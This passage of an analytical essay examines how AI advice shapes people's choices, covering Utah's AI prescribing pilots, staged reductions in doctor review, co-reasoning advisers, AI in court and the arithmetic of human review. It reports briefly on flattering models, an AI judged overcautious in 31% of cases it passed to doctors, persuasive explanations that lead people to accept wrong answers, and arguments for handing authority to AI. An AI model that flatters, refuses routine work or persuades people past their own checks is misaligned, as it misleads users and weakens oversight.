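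None of this shows that machines would make influence more unequal than it is now. Rich people and organisations already own newspapers and hire the best lobbyists, and much of what they pay for is misleading. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise compare the accuracy of models with that of human persuaders. In their experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the humans and others were far less accurate. Whether the public gains depends on which models campaigns use and which people those models replace.

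### When everyone asks the same adviser

Advice varies slightly from one nurse to another, but a handful of models could end up advising most of the people who ask for help. If those models tend to give the same answers, people's choices may become more alike.

The experiment with the specialists gives an idea of how strong this effect could be. Suppose that two specialists use agents with the same preference and that each follows it 86% of the time. They will make the same choice with a probability of

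0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

If specialists working alone would split evenly, two of them would agree half the time. The effect grows over several decisions. If the four choices of method are independent, which they may not be, two specialists would agree on all four about 33% of the time (0.76⁴) when using the same agent and about 6% of the time (0.5⁴) when working alone.

Agreement is good when a question has a right answer, such as whether people who move abroad still owe their student loans. People who consulted the model in Conlon and Schwardmann's study became more accurate as well as more alike in their answers.

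But shared advice makes a second opinion less useful. Suppose the nurse and a doctor each give bad advice in one case in ten, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be wrong in only one case in a hundred, so Joan can learn a lot by asking both. If both pass on advice from the same model, and it is wrong just as often, they will be wrong together in one case in ten, and their agreement will reassure her when it shouldn't. However, a developer who discovers the mistake can correct it for everyone at once, which is impossible with a thousand nurses.

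When a choice has no right answer, such as one between a father's safety and keeping his garden, people also learn from seeing others choose differently. If every family in Joan's street takes the same advice, she can't see how the alternative would have turned out.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that a flattering model, one that goes along with what each user already wants, does less to make users' choices alike. Making models less flattering may therefore make those choices more alike. The size of this effect will depend on whether the leading models favour the same side on open questions, which researchers could test by putting the same dilemmas to all of them.

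### Advising and deciding

In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about whether people should hand over decisions to AI as well as advice. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, stopping it would be irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

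Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed an Axios report and denied wanting anything different. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports Amodei's view that a society should not give up its legitimacy or self-determination to become safer or more efficient. Amodei opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often desirable to let it complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Axios stood by its report and points out that Altman's position resembles Amodei's.

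Others in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, calls this expectation a "silent consensus". He said in a lecture that it exists because people feel the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Believing that an outcome is inevitable is not a reason to favour it, though it may lead people to stop looking for ways to avoid it.

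Self-driving cars are a poor comparison for counsel. Almost everyone agrees that a car's safety should be judged by deaths and injuries per mile, and when a car is about to hit someone, there is no time to consult its passengers. Joan has weeks to decide, and there is no agreed way to weigh her father's falls against his garden. No one can show that a machine decides better than she does until someone settles how much each should count. Amodei himself has said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

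An adviser leaves that judgement with Joan, as Hobbes observed, and this is the main reason handing over counsel is less drastic than handing over decisions. But advice can gradually turn into a decision. The blogger benjosaur argues in *Does the human still make the decision?* that when machines do the work leading up to a policy decision, they shape what seems reasonable by the end, so the decision is no longer fully human even if a person makes the final choice. A good example is the specialists who followed a coin flip while feeling that the recommendation was their own.

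Institutions can also turn advice into something closer to a command. Suppose Joan's council consults a model about every family and pays only for the care the model recommends. If it recommends the home, Joan can still refuse, but she will have to pay for the night carer herself.

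## How can the work be divided between people and machines?

People who use AI for advice or persuasion usually hand over only part of the work. A machine can draft what a person delivers, edit what a person has written, handle routine cases, or ask questions and leave the answer to the user. Keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee a better result. In some experiments, people working with AI did worse than the AI alone, and people who are supposed to check its work often accept its mistakes.

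### Drafting and editing

A clinic can have a model draft replies to patients and a doctor read and send them. The doctor saves time, and the patient gets an answer from someone who could lose their licence over it. California law encourages this arrangement. *State Member Board Briefs* (2025) explains that clinics there must tell patients when generative AI wrote a message containing clinical information about them, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The arrangement fails when the doctor sends a draft without reading it carefully, because the patient then gets a machine's advice without a real check or a notice.

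A person can also write a reply and have a machine edit it. Kumar and colleagues tested this in their second study, using 25 posts from the self-discipline forum. For each post, a language model edited both the top-voted human comment and GPT-4o's reply in two ways. In one version it filled gaps it had found, and in the other it followed suggestions from the judges in the first study, who had each named one thing they would change. Then 49 new judges ranked the four edited replies without knowing where they came from.

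The judges most often preferred the human comment with the model's own edits, but they thought GPT-4o's reply with the model's own edits would do the most good over several months. The human comment edited according to the judges' suggestions came last in both rankings.

The replies also differed in length, so the comparison doesn't show that the suggestions made the advice worse. The original human comments averaged 113 words. They grew to 120 when the model followed the suggestions and to 317 when it chose what to add, despite instructions to make small edits and preserve the writer's voice. Even if the model kept every original word, almost two-thirds of the longer reply was new. The judges may have preferred the longer replies because they contained more advice. They also never ranked the unedited replies against the edited ones, so the evidence that editing helped comes from comparing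 two separate groups of judges.

Judges were less likely to think AI wrote the edited human comments than the edited GPT-4o replies. This helps a writer who wants to sound human, but it can mislead the reader. Suppose Joan's friend writes two honest sentences about her own mother's last winter at home, and a model adds eight tips about handrails and lighting. Joan will think her friend knows a lot about handrails, and she may hardly notice the two sentences that only her friend could have written.

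### Leaving routine cases to the machine

Another option is for the machine to handle easy cases and pass difficult ones to a person. Utah has tried this with prescriptions, which go further than advice because a pharmacist acts on them. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust a rule for one product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the industry agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In January 2026, the office let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs.

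Having AI renew prescriptions has clear possible benefits. Stanford HAI's *Utah's Experiment with AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* points out that many patients can't easily reach or afford a doctor, that doctors aren't paid for renewals requested by email, and that many long-term prescriptions hardly change.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when doctors were still reviewing the AI's decisions. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The second doctor therefore agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases (6 of every 9), which suggests that some of the AI's apparent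 mistakes were differences of opinion between doctors. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, but the state has started an independent review.

The system works only if the AI can recognise which cases aren't routine. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, objected in a letter to the state that a renewal often requires judgement about whether the patient's condition has changed, whether tests are overdue and whether side effects have appeared. For example, Joan's father might ask for more of the blood pressure tablets he has taken at the same dose for years. The request looks routine, but the tablets may be making him dizzy at night, and he doesn't mention his falls because he blames the bathroom rug. A doctor who saw him might notice the bruises. However, an AI can ask every patient about falls at every renewal, which a busy doctor answering emails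 may not do.

An AI can avoid this mistake by passing more cases to people, but then it saves them less work. Doctors thought Doctronic's AI had been overly cautious in 31% of the clinical cases it passed on, and the company says it can tune the system to approve more.

### How oversight loosens in Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah let the company Nolla Health use AI to issue first-time prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire, scan their faces from five angles and get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, for $4.99 a month. Patients with severe acne go to a doctor. Under the company's plan, doctors check less as the pilot goes on (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026).

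Nobody has published an error rate for the AI. Purely for illustration, suppose that 5% of its prescriptions are wrong and that a doctor who reviews a wrong prescription notices the problem 80% of the time. Two doctors independently review each prescription for the first 100 patients, so both would miss an error 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), if their oversights are unrelated:

| Patients | Doctors' review | Wrong prescriptions | Wrong ones that reach patients | Found by later review |
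|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two doctors, before the patient gets the prescription | 5 | 0.2 | – |
| Next 400 | One doctor, afterwards, at least weekly | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Each further 1,000 | One doctor, for a 10% sample each month | 50 | 50 | 4 |

The share of patients who get a wrong prescription rises from 0.2% to 5% as soon as review moves from before to after. It doesn't rise again when doctors start checking only a sample, but from then on they miss most of the errors. With full review afterwards, 4 of the 20 errors go unnoticed, and with the sample it is 46 of every 50. Doctors will also review every case with a side effect, so they should find some of those 46, especially the harmful ones. (The table assumes that full review ends with the 500th patient. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes it as covering about 500 further patients,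 which would mean 25 errors instead of 20.)

Nolla can move to the next stage only if doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, no patient suffers a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing. But 100 patients are too few to test the first two conditions well. If doctors would disagree with 8% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would still have about an 18% chance of passing the agreement test. A treatment that seriously harmed 3% of patients would have about a 5% chance of seriously harming none of the first 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰).

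This may be good enough for acne creams, because serious harm is unlikely and the company says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Utah demanded more evidence for riskier drugs. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that doctors must review the first 250 psychiatric renewals in advance, with an agreement rate above 98%, and that any case with signs of suicidality goes straight to a human clinician.

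Some doctors object to the whole approach. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's AI prescribing pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it started. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania described it as "giving something that is not human a medical license", as quoted in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). He doesn't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

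Neither the table nor the agreement test shows how patients would have fared without the AI. Some would have seen dermatologists, who also make mistakes, and others would have gone untreated. Nolla reports its patient numbers and outcomes to the state every month, but Utah can't learn whether the AI leaves people better off unless it also follows similar patients who don't use it.

### An adviser that asks questions

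In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Benjamin Lang proposes a co-reasoning adviser that leaves every decision, however routine, to the user. The adviser would keep one description of who the user is and another of who they want to become, and aim its advice at closing the gap. The user could dispute either description, and the adviser would have to find out why.

Suppose Joan said in spring that she wanted to keep her father at home whatever it took, but after his second fall she says that this isn't what she wants. The adviser may have misunderstood her in spring, she may have changed her mind, or she may be exhausted and disowning a goal she still holds. These can all sound the same, so the adviser asks questions. Adapting Lang's samples, it might ask what she felt when it suggested a night carer, whether she has ever managed something that first seemed too demanding, and what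 makes this time different. The more sudden and unexplained the change, the more explanation it would ask for. It would also have to give reasons for its own doubts, and it could not overrule her.

This has two advantages over an adviser that infers what Joan wants from her past choices. It uses what only she can report, such as how her father sounded on the telephone last night. It also lets her settle a hard choice by deciding, whereas predicting her choice means treating the answer as already fixed. Lang thinks this answers Queloz's objection to personalised advisers.

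The design could fail because of what Lang calls the interference problem. People tend to give machines more authority than they deserve, so Joan might believe a false statement about herself and change her behavior to match it. Lang expects the risk to be greatest for people who are isolated or impressionable and consult the adviser constantly. Lang suggests that the adviser should, by default, make only factual statements in neutral language. But a model can also steer people through its choice of questions, as argued in the previous section.

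Lang's approach to disputes has a further problem. The adviser would normally support the values its user has endorsed after deliberation, unless the user gives it reason to revise them. In Joan's case, it would favour the promise she made in spring and require her to justify changing her mind, even though she is tired and the promise may be ruining her health. A good friend might tell her that she needn't justify herself. Lang also says the adviser would need to be competent in every area of philosophy. The design has not been tested on users.

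### Arguing in court

Courts care more than most institutions about who is speaking. In July 2025 Adam Unikowsky, a prominent American appellate lawyer, gave Claude Opus 4 the complete record of *Williams v. Reed*, a US Supreme Court case, and had it answer questions from the oral argument as counsel. Bar and Bench's *Automating oral arguments* reports that he called the result "outstanding". When asked about the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, Claude gave three different, coherent answers. Unikowsky said he could not have come up with those in six hours.

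Only one expert judged the answers, in a single case, and he knew they came from a machine. The questions also came from a past argument, so no judge could press Claude on a weak point in its own answers. But the test suggests that a model can quickly find a good answer to an unexpected question, which is a demanding part of an advocate's job.

Harshvardhan Mudgal and Kirti Goel's main objections in their Bar and Bench article are that a good advocate knows when to concede a point or stay silent, and that a model has no strategy and only varies its word patterns. Judges could test these objections by marking whether a model concedes the right points.

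Their other objection concerns the role. Somebody puts their name to every statement in court, so the court can punish dishonesty and carelessness. They cite *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a court sanctioned lawyers for citing precedents invented by AI. They think the case illustrates a gap in accountability, but it seems to show the opposite, because the lawyers had signed the document and had to answer for it. The harder problem they raise is what the law should expect of a reasonable lawyer who relies on a system whose workings nobody can inspect.

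An obvious compromise is for the model to prepare answers and a lawyer to choose among them and speak. In the essay *Trust Me*, Clark, a law professor at the University of Michigan, defends a broader division of work. Clark expects AI to surpass lawyers in much of their technical work, and wants lawyers to concentrate on persuading people by understanding how they see the world, helping clients work out what they want, and sharing the weight of difficult decisions.

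The case for keeping persuasion in human hands is the weakest of these. Clark says that human lawyers persuade differently, and that imagining how others see us teaches us uncomfortable truths about ourselves. That benefits the lawyer, but a client facing prison wants whoever is most likely to win. The case for having a lawyer share responsibility with the client is stronger. Clark means that the lawyer feels responsible, rather than being legally liable, and so can look the client in the eye and say that they aren't alone with the decision. Better answers from a model would not supply this. But Clark admits that some clients want only expertise, and that lawyers may soon have less to offer them.

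### Are people and AI better together?

Whether a reviewer improves on a machine depends on two numbers: how many of its wrong answers the reviewer corrects, and how many of its right answers the reviewer spoils. If the machine is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and wrongly overrules a share *w* of its right ones, their joint accuracy is

a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

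This is higher than the machine's own accuracy only if (1 − a) × c is larger than a × w. Suppose the reviewer wrongly overrules 5% of right answers. The share of wrong answers they must correct just to break even rises steeply as the machine gets better:

| Machine's accuracy alone | Wrong answers the reviewer must correct |
|---|---|
| 70% | 12% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | impossible |

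The formula weights all errors equally. A doctor who makes a few harmless prescriptions worse but stops a dangerous one may be worth having, even if average accuracy falls.

Experiments show that people struggle to tell a machine's right answers from its wrong ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged from a table of facts whether someone earned above a certain income, or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

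The explanations made people follow GPT-4o more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so people's accuracy didn't detectably improve. People made these mistakes even though the researchers told them after every answer whether it was correct. In an exploratory analysis, the more persuasive explanations seemed to slow people down and make them worse at spotting wrong predictions. This is a problem for any arrangement where a person checks a model's advice, because the person also reads the model's reasons.

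Marusich and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues on logic questions from the American law school admission test. People helped by a model were 10% more accurate than people without one, but in a setting where the model was equally likely to be right or wrong, they were 4% less accurate than the model alone. In Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, people who consulted a model identified fewer conditions than the model alone or people without one. Debaters who practised with AI still persuaded people less than the AI did.

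Reviewers do sometimes question a model's work. Doctronic's doctors questioned 9% of the AI's renewals, perhaps because they knew their job was to look for mistakes. But a second doctor usually disagreed with them, so it is unclear how many real mistakes they caught. Teams of people and models may also do better at writing than at judging. Kumar and colleagues' judges placed a human comment with a model's additions above a GPT-4o reply edited in the same way, but in only one of two rankings.

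### Which laws keep advice for people?

Most laws on this subject protect licensed professions, not advice in general. Illinois passed one of the strictest in 2025, which bars AI from providing therapy but still lets licensed therapists use it for administrative work.

California regulates how companies present health advice from AI. Under its bill *AB 489*, licensing boards can act against violations, including by seeking an injunction. According to the Medical Board of California (2025), the bill's author worried that chatbots "can convincingly mimic a health professional" to people who know little about health or computers. Companies can still offer the advice itself, provided that nobody mistakes the chatbot for a health professional.

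The line between human and machine work is hard to draw in a conversation. In 2024 Utah made an agreement with ElizaChat, which develops a wellness app for teenagers. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* explains that the company must refer severe cases to trusted adults, and has 30 days to fix the problem if the app strays into therapy that would require a licence. The 30 days are there because such lapses are expected. A teenager may start by talking about homework and go on to talk about self-harm, so no one can know beforehand which conversations will need a therapist.

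None of these laws cover Joan's question about the care home, because no profession has the exclusive right to advise people on what to do about their parents. Her chatbot may advise her without anyone reviewing what it writes.

### The case against sharing the work

Critics of partial automation can argue that it combines the drawbacks of both methods. For its first 100 patients, Nolla needs two doctors to approve a prescription that one doctor could have written. The savings come later, and they depend on how little the doctors check. Suppose a renewal takes a doctor ten minutes without AI, and the AI passes 28% of cases to a doctor, as Doctronic's did. If the doctor spends two minutes checking each of the others, the average is 4.2 minutes per case (0.28 × 10 + 0.72 × 2). If a proper check takes eight minutes, the average is 8.6, and the AI saves little time. A company under pressure to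 cut costs will therefore prefer the quick check, which is the most likely to miss mistakes. Better instructions can replace some checking, as when Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, but somebody still has to find out whether the instructions work.

Sharing the work can also hide who is responsible. If a doctor has two minutes to approve a message and forty more waiting, the doctor's signature mainly gives the company someone to blame. Clark fears that professionals will also try to escape blame, by telling clients that the recommendation came from the machine and that the machine is reliable.

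Human review may not last, either. Clark expects that lawyers will soon be unable to double-check AI because the systems will outperform them and become harder to understand. The break-even table also suggests that review becomes less useful as machines improve, since a reviewer who raises the accuracy of a machine that is right 70% of the time can lower the accuracy of one that is right 99% of the time. In Utah, the plan from the start was to reduce the doctors' role. Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13, and Doctronic wants to add more drugs.

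A division of work that changes over time isn't always objectionable. If an AI turns out to prescribe acne cream as safely as dermatologists do, their time is better spent on melanoma. Such changes matter more when people accept a machine because they expect a person to keep checking it. A family might agree to let a model plan their father's care on the understanding that a nurse approves each change, and find two years later that the nurse reviews one plan in ten.

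No regulator will check whether Joan is still making her own decisions. If the model's suggestions about carers, medicines and money keep turning out well, she may start agreeing to them without reading the reasons, and by the time it suggests the care home she may be out of the habit of asking why.
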